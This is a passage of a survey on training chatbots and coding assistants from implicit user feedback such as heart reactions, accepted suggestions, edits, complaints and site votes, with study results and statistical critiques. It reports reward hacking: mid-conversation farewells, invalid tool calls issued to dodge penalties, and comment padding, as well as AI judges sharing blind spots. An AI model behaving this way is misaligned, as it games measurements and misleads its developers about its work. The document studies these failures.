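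The reward model was a small Llama 3 model that read up to ten turns of conversation and estimated the probability that the latest message would get a heart. It was trained on a million messages, and the researchers raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them to learn from.

Hearts come from separate conversations, so they do not form pairs. To see how much this matters, the researchers took a public set of preference pairs and kept only one answer from each. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. But annotators had rejected the answers marked as bad in that test, whereas a bad example in the heart data is a message that nobody reacted to.

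Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. All three used a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages containing "bye" |
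|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means about 280 more per million messages. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many.

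Han and colleagues report the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages aren't meaningful because only differences between rewards are. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the most heavily trained version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the answer from the version with a weight of 0.1 about 52% of the time.

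### Why goodbyes became more common

When people end a pleasant conversation, they often leave a heart on the farewell message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model therefore scored farewells highly, and training made the policy produce more of them.

This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. In the original conversations, a friendly ending led to both the farewell and the heart. Adding a farewell halfway through a conversation does not improve it. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and got a version of "Bye! Take care" each time. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a question about half as often as the baseline did.

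The farewells probably account for little of the rise in hearts. They appeared in about two more messages per hundred than before. If each was still twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, the extra farewells would raise total hearts by only about 2%. Tone more likely explains most of the increase, because the trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat.

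Lowering the weight on hearts prevented the repeated farewells but also lost much of the gain. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A farewell would then earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a question.

### Accurate predictions of hearts

Before training on the reward model, Han and colleagues tested its predictions on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. They averaged the reward model's scores for each version on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the changes in hearts when users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. They conclude that hearts are a "solid proxy for user satisfaction".

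The correlation is between predicted and actual hearts, so it does not support that conclusion. It would be just as high if people gave hearts only for flattery and the reward model had learned to detect flattery.

In the later experiment, the reward model's average score rose by 18% for the version with a weight of 0.1 and by 33% for the one with a weight of 0.3. Both figures fall within the margins of error for the real increases in hearts. The reward model was still predicting hearts reasonably well while helpfulness fell and farewells multiplied, so a more accurate predictor would not have prevented either problem.

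Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. They recommend using it in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Silence is not dislike

In the heart data, the 999 messages in every thousand without a heart count as negative examples, though many of their readers were probably satisfied. Researchers call this the problem of missing negatives. The log contains some answers that people liked and many that they may or may not have liked, but none that they definitely disliked.

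If everyone who liked an answer were equally likely to react, the count of reactions would still rank answers correctly. It fails when some good answers attract more reactions than others. Suppose a million people see answer A, a plain explanation of a tax rule, and another million see answer B, a warm message of encouragement:

| | Share who like it | Share of those who react | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
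| Answer A | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 600 |
| Answer B | 40% | 5 in 1,000 | 2,000 |

Answer B appears over three times as good as A, although fewer people like it. Of the 999,400 people who did not react to A, 599,400 liked it, so counting silence as dislike mislabels 60% of those cases.

The same bias affects safety. Han and colleagues found that their reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. Filtering these cases out of the training data made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

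### Inverse-propensity weighting

One correction is to give more weight to reactions from people who seldom react. Here, a propensity is the probability that a person who likes an answer will react to it. With N views, the developer estimates the share of people who like the answer as

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

where yᵢ is 1 if view i led to a reaction and 0 if it did not, and eᵢ is the propensity. Each reaction to A counts as 1,000 people, which gives 600,000 out of a million, or 60%. Each reaction to B counts as 200 people, which gives 40%. The ranking is now correct.

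*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin for its statistical method. Search engine researchers later applied the method to clicks. People click on the first search result partly because they are more likely to see it. If 80% of users look at the first result and 20% look at the fifth, a click on the fifth should count four times as much as a click on the first. A search engine can estimate these probabilities by swapping results at random for some users and measuring how the clicks change.

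A developer cannot run such a simple experiment on reactions to a chatbot's answers, because the propensity to react depends on the topic, the tone and the person. Nor can the developer work out the propensity from the reactions alone. Answer B would get 2,000 reactions if 20% of people liked it and 10 in 1,000 of those reacted, but also if everyone liked it and 2 in 1,000 reacted. If the developer assumes a propensity of 2 in 1,000 for both answers, the formula estimates that 30% of people like A and 100% like B, so the worse answer still scores higher.

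Small propensities also make the estimate noisy. With 10,000 views instead of a million, A would get about six reactions, and its estimate of 60% would have a standard error of 24 points. A developer could ask a random sample of users whether they liked an answer and use their replies to estimate the propensities. But some users would ignore the question, and they may differ from those who reply.

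In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this kind of weighting explained 5.5% of the variation in the true labels of HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Treating silence as dislike without any weighting explained 11.8%. The weighted version also treated silence as dislike, so it corrected at most one of the two problems.

### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues, from the social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities, tried to correct both problems together. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that two hidden factors determine whether a user copies an answer: whether the user likes it and whether the user is inclined to act in that situation.

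| | Disposed to act | Not disposed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Does not copy |
| Dislikes the answer | Does not copy | Does not copy |

Three of the four groups look identical in the log. ImplicitRM therefore trains one small network to estimate the probability a that the user likes the answer, and another to estimate the probability t that the user is disposed to act. When the user does not copy the answer, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

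$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{a(1 - t)}{1 - at}$$

Suppose a is 0.6. For a factual question, where people usually copy a good answer, t might be 0.9. The formula then gives 0.13, so the missing copy is strong evidence of dislike. In casual chat, t might be 0.1, and the formula gives 0.57, close to the original 0.6. The method trains both networks on these probabilities as soft labels, then recalculates the probabilities and repeats.

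ImplicitRM assumes that copying an answer always means the user liked it, which ignores accidental clicks and people who copy a bad answer to complain about it. It also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user likes the answer is independent of how inclined they are to act. This may not hold for an annoyed user who would have copied a good answer.

Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting training error is unbiased if the estimated probabilities for the four groups are correct, but estimating them correctly is the original problem. The log records only how often people copy an answer, which is the product of a and t. Swapping a and t would fit the log equally well, so no one can tell from the data alone which network has learned preferences and which has learned habits.

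The researchers tested the method on three existing datasets by hiding labels to imitate user behaviour. The table shows the share of variation in the true labels that each method explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 11.8% | 14.6% | 55.4% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 5.5% | 14.8% | 59.1% |
| Best of the other methods | 27.9% | 47.5% | 75.4% |
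| ImplicitRM | 31.1% | 52.1% | 78.7% |

Ignoring the possibility that silent users were satisfied lowered ImplicitRM's result on PKU-SafeRLHF to 68.5%. Leaving the second network untrained lowered it to 64.6%.

These results are encouraging about missing negatives but provide less evidence about unequal propensities. In the simulation, the chance that a user acted depended on whether the answer was good, and the researchers then hid some of the good answers' labels at random. They do not describe making one kind of good answer more likely to attract a reaction than another, which is what misleads the developer in the case of A and B. They also tested only cases where at least 10% of good answers led to a signal. If people liked half of the messages in Meta's data, only about 0.2% of the liked messages would have received a heart.

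Policies trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better on safety tests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, an AI judge rated 92.6% of one model's answers safe, compared with 83.8% when training counted silence as dislike. However, the hidden labels came from ratings of how harmful each answer was, whereas real users who want a harmful answer would be more likely to copy it than a refusal.

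### Clicks with a fair comparison

Some products avoid part of this problem because they record every view and can compare two texts in otherwise similar conditions. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how clicks were used to train AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. Facebook advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. The researchers turned these tests into preference pairs, treating the text with more clicks per view as the better one.

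Most people who do not click on an ad have no objection to its text. But when two versions share the same picture and product, the difference between their click rates is evidence about the text itself. A reward model trained on such pairs also ranked similar texts better than one trained to predict each text's click rate. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's delivery system favours versions that perform well and may show them to somewhat different people.

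In a ten-week randomised trial with 34,849 advertisers, Jiang and colleagues compared AdLlama with a model trained to imitate good rewrites. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%. Its training needed a length penalty, because without one the model wrote text that was too long.

A click is an obvious goal for an advertisement, but it is a proxy for sales, which are what advertisers mainly want. Jiang and colleagues did not use sales because they are too rare to give a clear signal. For an answer to a question, a click is usually a less direct measure of whether the user achieved their aim.

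### Accepted and rejected code

Coding assistants produce many more signals than chatbots. As a programmer types, the assistant displays a suggestion in grey, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on. The code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests for such suggestions a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

They trained the suggestion model directly on these choices. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

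$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is lower. The training method needs users' responses to suggestions from the current model, so Cursor released a new version and collected responses to it every one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones.

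A rejected suggestion is better evidence than a missing heart reaction, because the programmer was working at that spot and needed only one key to accept. But it still requires interpretation. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds, so someone who takes twelve seconds to read a long suggestion would count as having rejected it.

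Acceptance also has weaknesses as a target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, but then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, such as a closing bracket, that are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub now also measures how many characters users accept and then keep, and reports that a newer model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version of that model's training rewarded longer suggestions too much, and the model padded its code with comments until GitHub added a penalty for them.

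### What an edit shows

Suppose an employee at the shop asks an assistant to draft a reply to the customer with the late parcel. The draft reads, "We are very sorry about the delay." The employee deletes "very" and adds, "What is your order number?" Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a developer can use such an edit in three ways:

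- The edited reply is an example for the model to imitate.
- The two versions form a preference pair, with the edited one preferred.
- The amount of editing is a cost that training can try to reduce. Here the employee changed six words in a draft of seven, for a cost of about 0.86.

The user has written the better answer, unlike in WildFeedback, and has left the acceptable parts unchanged. The words before the first change cancel out in the DPO formula because they are equally probable in both versions. Training therefore concentrates on the first change and what follows it.

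The best use of an edit depends on how thorough it is. If the user corrects every fault, the edited version is a good example for a model to imitate. If the user corrects only the worst fault, the edited version still has the others, but it is better than the draft, so the two form a valid preference pair.

Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had lists of preferences, such as brief text in bullet points. "Thorough" users edited according to the whole list, and "partial" users according to a random part of it. The table shows how much editing a thorough user later had to do, so lower figures are better:

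| Training on edits | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved summaries when users edited thoroughly, but hardly at all when they edited only partially. DPO was more useful with partial edits, but it produced worse summaries than no training when edits were thorough. It also tended to produce models that repeated text until they reached the length limit. No method was best in every case. Choosing among the trained models during use, based on how much editing each one's drafts needed, had the smallest worst-case shortfall.

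A language model made all the edits, following a fixed list of preferences. Real people edit less consistently, and some will send an imperfect draft unchanged because they are in a hurry. The log would then show no edits, just as it would if they were completely satisfied.

### Code that users keep

Programmers have more reason than most users to correct a poor answer, because they depend on the result. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method built on this idea at Tencent Cloud. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system saves the code just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code, the system records what is now between the two pieces, which may be the original suggestion, an edited version or something else the programmer wrote.

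The recorded code often goes far beyond what the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, so a language model cuts it down to the next logical unit. Another check removes faulty code, passwords and doubtful cases. The method also keeps some cases where the programmer added nothing, so the assistant learns when to suggest nothing. The assistant then learns to imitate the remaining examples.

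Over five months of improvements to this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users it was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for a model trained without the method. The share of all code that came from the assistant rose much less inside the company, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so accepted suggestions may have become shorter, or the assistant may have made fewer suggestions. Dong and colleagues trimmed the examples so a user could check each one within seconds, which could raise acceptance without improving the code.

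Keeping a suggested line of code is still stronger evidence of approval than a heart reaction, because a programmer who keeps faulty code may have to repair it later, while a heart commits the user to nothing. The AI's developer also learns what happened to every suggestion, so they don't have to interpret a lack of response. When the programmer edits a line, the edit shows where the fault was.

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor uses this evidence to evaluate its coding agent, which can make changes across a whole project. The company measures the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed periods. It also uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of dissatisfaction.

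Cursor also trains its agent, Composer, on users' responses, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often after this training, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they reflect what happened to the work afterwards, not only whether users liked it at first sight.

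Training on these signals also led to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid tool command, such as an invalid request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Both cases are versions of the missing-negative problem in which the policy affects which failures enter the data.

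Programmers may also keep code that isn't good. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer may leave a quick workaround in place as a "compromise", and Echo would treat it as the correct answer. A programmer who does not notice a security flaw will keep that too. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which the maintainers of software projects accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes that the coding agent Claude Code had proposed. But it was still unclear whether such high acceptance goes with lasting quality or whether faults build up over months.

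## Tests of AI judges against user feedback and engagement

Most researchers who train models on user signals have an AI judge grade the result. If the judge's standards differ from users', it may miss improvements that came from their feedback. Researchers disagree about whether this has happened with models trained on users' follow-up messages. A separate comparison of AI preferences with votes on public websites shows how far the two can differ.

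### Gains on short questions, losses on long ones

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied 75 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. They labelled every user message after the first, whereas earlier annotators had labelled only some. The second user message contained feedback in 58% of the LMSYS conversations and 88% of the WildChat ones. Agreement between two annotators on what counted as feedback had a kappa of 0.70.

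Praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 user messages of each kind from each collection and scored them for toxicity. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise scored lower on a seven-item quality checklist, at 0.18 against 0.31 for random requests. Many of them were attempts to get round a model's safety training, in which users gave praise as encouragement. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones, at 0.33 against 0.31, mainly because they were more creative, though they were less specific and less technical.

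The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. For each one, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to the original request, one after reading the first answer and the complaint, and the other from the request alone. A reward model then compared the two. Even when it could see the complaint, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in fewer than half of cases: 48% for LMSYS and 44% for WildChat. When it could not, those figures fell to 19% and 9%.

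Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to imitate the new answers and had GPT-4 grade the results. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, scored out of 10, and WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. All the figures below come from conversations that contained a complaint, so the only difference within each pair is whether GPT-4o-mini saw it:

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench: complaint hidden | MT-Bench: complaint shown | WildBench: complaint hidden | WildBench: complaint shown |
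|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a noisy training signal. They suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. Suppose a user asks for a chart and then asks for a label on the vertical axis. A model trained on the improved chart learns to add labels unasked, which helps with a brief request but may be a mistake when a long request already describes the whole chart.

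Some of the noise came from the detector rather than the users. GPT-4o-mini identified the complaints for this experiment. On the fully labelled conversations, it missed almost two thirds of the real feedback, and only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback really were feedback. The training data must therefore have included many answers rewritten to fix faults that nobody had complained about.

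### The case against the grader

Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, who had earlier trained models on answers that users praised, replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that users' complaints do improve answers and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement.

The researchers took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, each revised the criticised answers once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the revisions in two ways. To measure resolution, it read the complaint and one revision and decided whether the revision dealt with the complaint. To measure preference, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

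| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the issue without the complaint | 70% | 26% |
| Resolved the issue with the complaint | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without the complaint | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Cases where only the revision made with the complaint resolved the issue | 215 | 274 |
| Judge preferred that revision in those cases | 34% | 54% |

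The last row is the central evidence. In these 215 and 274 cases, only one revision had fixed the problem, and the judge often chose the one that hadn't. Preferring that revision would be reasonable if both had fixed the problem, since it might be better written.

Errors of this size could hide a real improvement. Suppose training on complaints fixes a fault in 20 of every 100 answers and changes nothing else that matters. If the judge errs on those 20 as often as it did on Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it will choose the new answer in about seven cases and the old one in about 13. If it splits the other 80 evenly, the improved model will lose by about 53 to 47.

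### How well the reply holds up

The measure of resolution is the weakest part of the test, because an AI that had read the complaint decided whether a revision resolved it. That AI may credit a revision that repeats the user's words without solving the problem. When people checked 65 of its verdicts on real conversations, their agreement with it was low (kappa 0.24). Some of the 215 cases therefore probably do not belong in the group.

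The conclusion could still hold if many cases were misclassified, though. If a third of the 215 cases were wrongly included, and the judge rightly rejected the revision made with the complaint in all of them, it would have been right in only 73 of the other 143 cases (51%). If half the cases were wrongly included, the figure would be 68%. The kappa does not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

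The reply also covers only some complaints. Gemini 3 Flash classified 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to anyone asking the same question, and the researchers dropped the rest, such as the late request for a vegan recipe. An annotator agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. Liu and colleagues did not filter feedback this way, so about half of their complaints may have expressed wishes that other users did not share. Both groups could therefore be right if unfiltered feedback is noisy and AI judges undervalue the useful part.

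To get a firmer standard, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in OpenAI's o3 answers to 500 difficult requests. They reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, swapped a name or number, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, they changed an instruction to delete inactive users from a database so that it deleted all users. People judged 92% of a sample of the altered answers clearly wrong, and they agreed with the grader much more closely on whether revisions had fixed the errors, with a kappa of 0.81.

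Feedback again helped the models fix errors. When a simulated user explained the fix, the share of errors resolved rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49.2% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. Even feedback that said only "Wrong." raised the share by about three and ten points, respectively. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose that revision in 54.6% of 205 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 80.8% of 574 cases for Qwen3-8B.

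The judge could detect most of these errors when the answers were otherwise almost identical. It chose o3's original answer over the damaged version at least 96% of the time. Revisions differ in many other ways. Those made without feedback contained more changes of style, while those made with feedback contained more corrections of fact, logic or missing content. A judge that favours polished writing could therefore prefer a neater answer that was still wrong. But the 205 cases also contain the errors that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix unaided, which are probably harder to spot.

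No one knows how often people would have chosen the corrected revisions. The researchers tried a small human comparison but found it too difficult because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. They also trained no models, so their results don't show why using complaints lowered Liu and colleagues' WildBench scores. WildBench's requests come from other people, and a model that added unwanted material to its answers would deserve a lower score from any judge.

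### When the improver and the judge miss the same errors

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that if a model cannot find an error when revising an answer, it will also miss the error when judging. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions, using only cases where the feedback had made the difference. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed by itself, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback.

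This is correlated failure, in which the improver and the judge go wrong on the same cases. It is especially damaging to tests of user feedback, because feedback is most useful when it contains information the improver could not work out, and a judge similar to the improver is least likely to recognise the correction in those cases. Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern, because an error that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for others.

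A much stronger judge seems to help. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Qwen3-8B's corrected revisions 80.8% of the time, while Qwen3-8B chose them only 67.6% of the time when judging its own work. In a smaller trial with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 95.2% of the relevant cases. It had almost no advantage over Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer to it in ability (54.6% against 54.4%). Developers training their best model don't have a much stronger model to use as a judge.

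Using a different judge of similar ability is only a limited safeguard. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges decided whether answers from 39 models were correct, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate. Every judge favoured models whose answers to a multiple-choice version of the test resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

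Adding judges provides limited extra information because they often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one in the whole test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of automatic judge from a different company.

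The result also depends on what the judge sees. In the experiments of Jin and colleagues, follow-up messages made a clear difference when the judge knew the user's earlier conversations, but very little difference on general requests. The judge may have needed the history to recognise the benefit, or other people may have benefited little. The human evaluation does not show which explanation is right, because participants compared the trained models only with the original Llama.

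### Votes on question-and-answer sites

Public votes offer a standard that does not come from AI judges. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They studied which qualities earn votes and whether language models predict the same ones.

Raw vote counts mostly reflect how many people saw a question. The best answer to an obscure question may get 50 votes, while one near the bottom on a famous question gets 500. Zhang and colleagues therefore ranked answers only against others to the same question and divided each ranking into four levels. For the main experiment, they chose 900 questions with one real answer at each level. Four models then wrote their own answers to the same questions, aiming for each level, from an answer that would rank last to one that would be "highly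 viral".

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored every answer for logic (claims, evidence and explicit reasoning), feeling (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (readable, striking or quotable writing). Its scores closely followed those of human annotators on a sample. The table shows how strongly each quality rose with the level of the answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The AI answers in it are also DeepSeek's:

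| Answers | Logic | Feeling | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, subjective questions | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| AI, subjective questions | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Real, objective questions | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| AI, objective questions | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

When asked for a more popular answer, the model added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step justification. Real votes had a slightly negative relationship with such reasoning and a modest positive one with expression. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch "logic overbinding". But the model added feeling and expression nearly as much as logic. It wrongly associated every quality with winning votes, when most had little connection with them.

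The transfer test checks whether a rule learned from one set of answers works on the other. The researchers trained a small program to predict an answer's level from its scores. When the program was trained and tested on AI answers, its rankings had a correlation of 0.947 with the intended levels. A program trained on real answers ranked AI answers fairly well, at 0.759, but one trained on AI answers ranked real answers no better than chance, at −0.073. This difference makes sense because a rule that relies on expression still works on AI answers, where expression rises with the level, while a rule that relies on logic fails on real answers.

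AI judges did little better when they ranked the real answers directly. Claude's rankings had a correlation of 0.182 with the votes, while the correlations for ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were between −0.127 and −0.004. All four picked the top-voted answer less often than the 25% expected from guessing. A program trained on real answers reached a correlation of only 0.359, so the scores left most of the variation in votes unexplained.

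### Why a vote is not a grade

Zhang and colleagues name several of these causes themselves, including exposure, timing, the author's identity, the site's ranking system and the habits of its community. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's popularity but not for these causes. Suppose 10,000 people see an early answer and 1% vote for it, while 200 see a later one and 10% vote for it. The early answer gets 100 votes and the later one gets 20. If the site then shows the leading answer first, the gap will grow.

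Voters also rarely have to act on the advice, unlike the person who asked, and may enjoy a witty reply that doesn't help someone with a tax problem. An AI judge that ranks careful reasoning above a joke disagrees with voters who favour the joke, but may be a better guide to which answer would help.

The human evaluation supports this distinction. A hundred university students compared AI answers with real ones, without seeing votes or authors, and chose the one they would like or endorse. They preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of comparisons before any correction, although they thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. The explicit reasoning that earned few votes on the sites evidently did not put the students off.

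Zhang and colleagues' correction method, Ontology-Masked Reasoning Autoencoding (OMRA), rewrites a finished AI answer. DeepSeek first marks passages that spell out the reasoning at length, such as numbered steps and sentences linking a claim to its evidence. The method blanks out these passages, and a model fills the gaps with shorter text that keeps the answer's position and facts. Finally, the method checks for remaining over-explanation.

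OMRA reduced the distance between the scores of AI and real answers by an average of 54.4% across the four models. Showing a model one real answer at the intended level reduced the distance by about 36%. Part of the gain came from length, since OMRA made DeepSeek's answers 29% shorter. Giving DeepSeek both a real answer and a length limit reduced the distance by 57.3%, compared with 74.9% for OMRA.

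The measurement is partly circular because the same DeepSeek model marks passages with too much reasoning and later scores the rewritten answers for reasoning. Removing the marked passages should therefore lower its scores. The students provide a more independent check. They preferred the corrected answers to real ones in 67.4% of comparisons, seven points higher than for the uncorrected answers, but the margins of error overlap.

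### A test that does not rest on the judge

An AI judge cannot be the only measure of a remedy for its own bias. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, it will score answers lower when the remedy makes them suitably short. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student asks a model for plainer and shorter feedback. A judge biased towards length scores the new version 0.08 points lower out of 25, which looks like a tie. The student cannot tell from that result whether the change failed or the judge did not detect the improvement.

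A fair test of user feedback could start by training two policies on the same conversations, as Liu and colleagues did, one on answers written with access to the user's complaint and the other on answers written without it. It would need to grade the policies differently than they did.

A program can grade tasks that have a definite outcome. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes tests of AI agents that compare the final state of a database with the state the user wanted. In the parcel example, the program could check whether the shop's records now contain a request to trace the order. Such a check doesn't miss errors the way a judge does, but it cannot show where a failed conversation went wrong. Planted errors can serve the same purpose for written answers if a program or an expert confirms the repair.

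Whether a response is useful or suits someone's taste is best judged by the person who asked for it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that writes research reports for a particular scientist, and it did well in tests with simulated users and AI judges. They then interviewed 21 real users for 90 minutes each. The users were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced, but identified nine kinds of fault that the earlier tests had missed, such as overstating a user's expertise. AI judges' predictions of the users' ratings were never better than always guessing the most common rating. Balepur and colleagues also found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a major 2025 conference included studies of real end users.

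To compare the two policies, a developer could therefore pick users' new requests at random and show each user one answer from each policy, in random order and without labels. Users would give a better verdict after trying to act on the answer than at first sight.

The AI judge can still grade a much larger set, as long as the developer uses the users' verdicts to correct its average error. Those verdicts must cover both policies, because a judge biased towards longer answers will misjudge the two by different amounts. With 400 user comparisons alone, a policy would need to win about 55% of them to be distinguishable from an even split. Detecting a true win rate of 52%, which is closer to many of the gains in this field, would take at least 2,400 comparisons.

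## How user signals mislead training

Training on user reactions can teach a policy the wrong behaviour, even though users are the best judges of whether an answer suited them. Users who react may differ from those who do not. Many prefer an answer that pleases them to one that helps them, and a few are easy to manipulate. Users also cannot object to errors they have not noticed.

### Who gives feedback

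Shi and colleagues found complaints in 13,582 of the conversations behind WildFeedback and praise in 5,447, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The ratio among individual messages was 3.4 to 1, because conversations with any complaint contained two on average. Training on every complaint therefore gives extra weight to users who keep objecting, and none to those who leave without complaining after one bad answer.

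In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a joint project with the online marketplace eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with AI features. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on the AI. The rest almost always invited complaints, but asked for praise less often or in less detail. Some phone versions accepted only complaints, and others accepted no feedback even though the web version did. Several products hid the feedback buttons until the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it.

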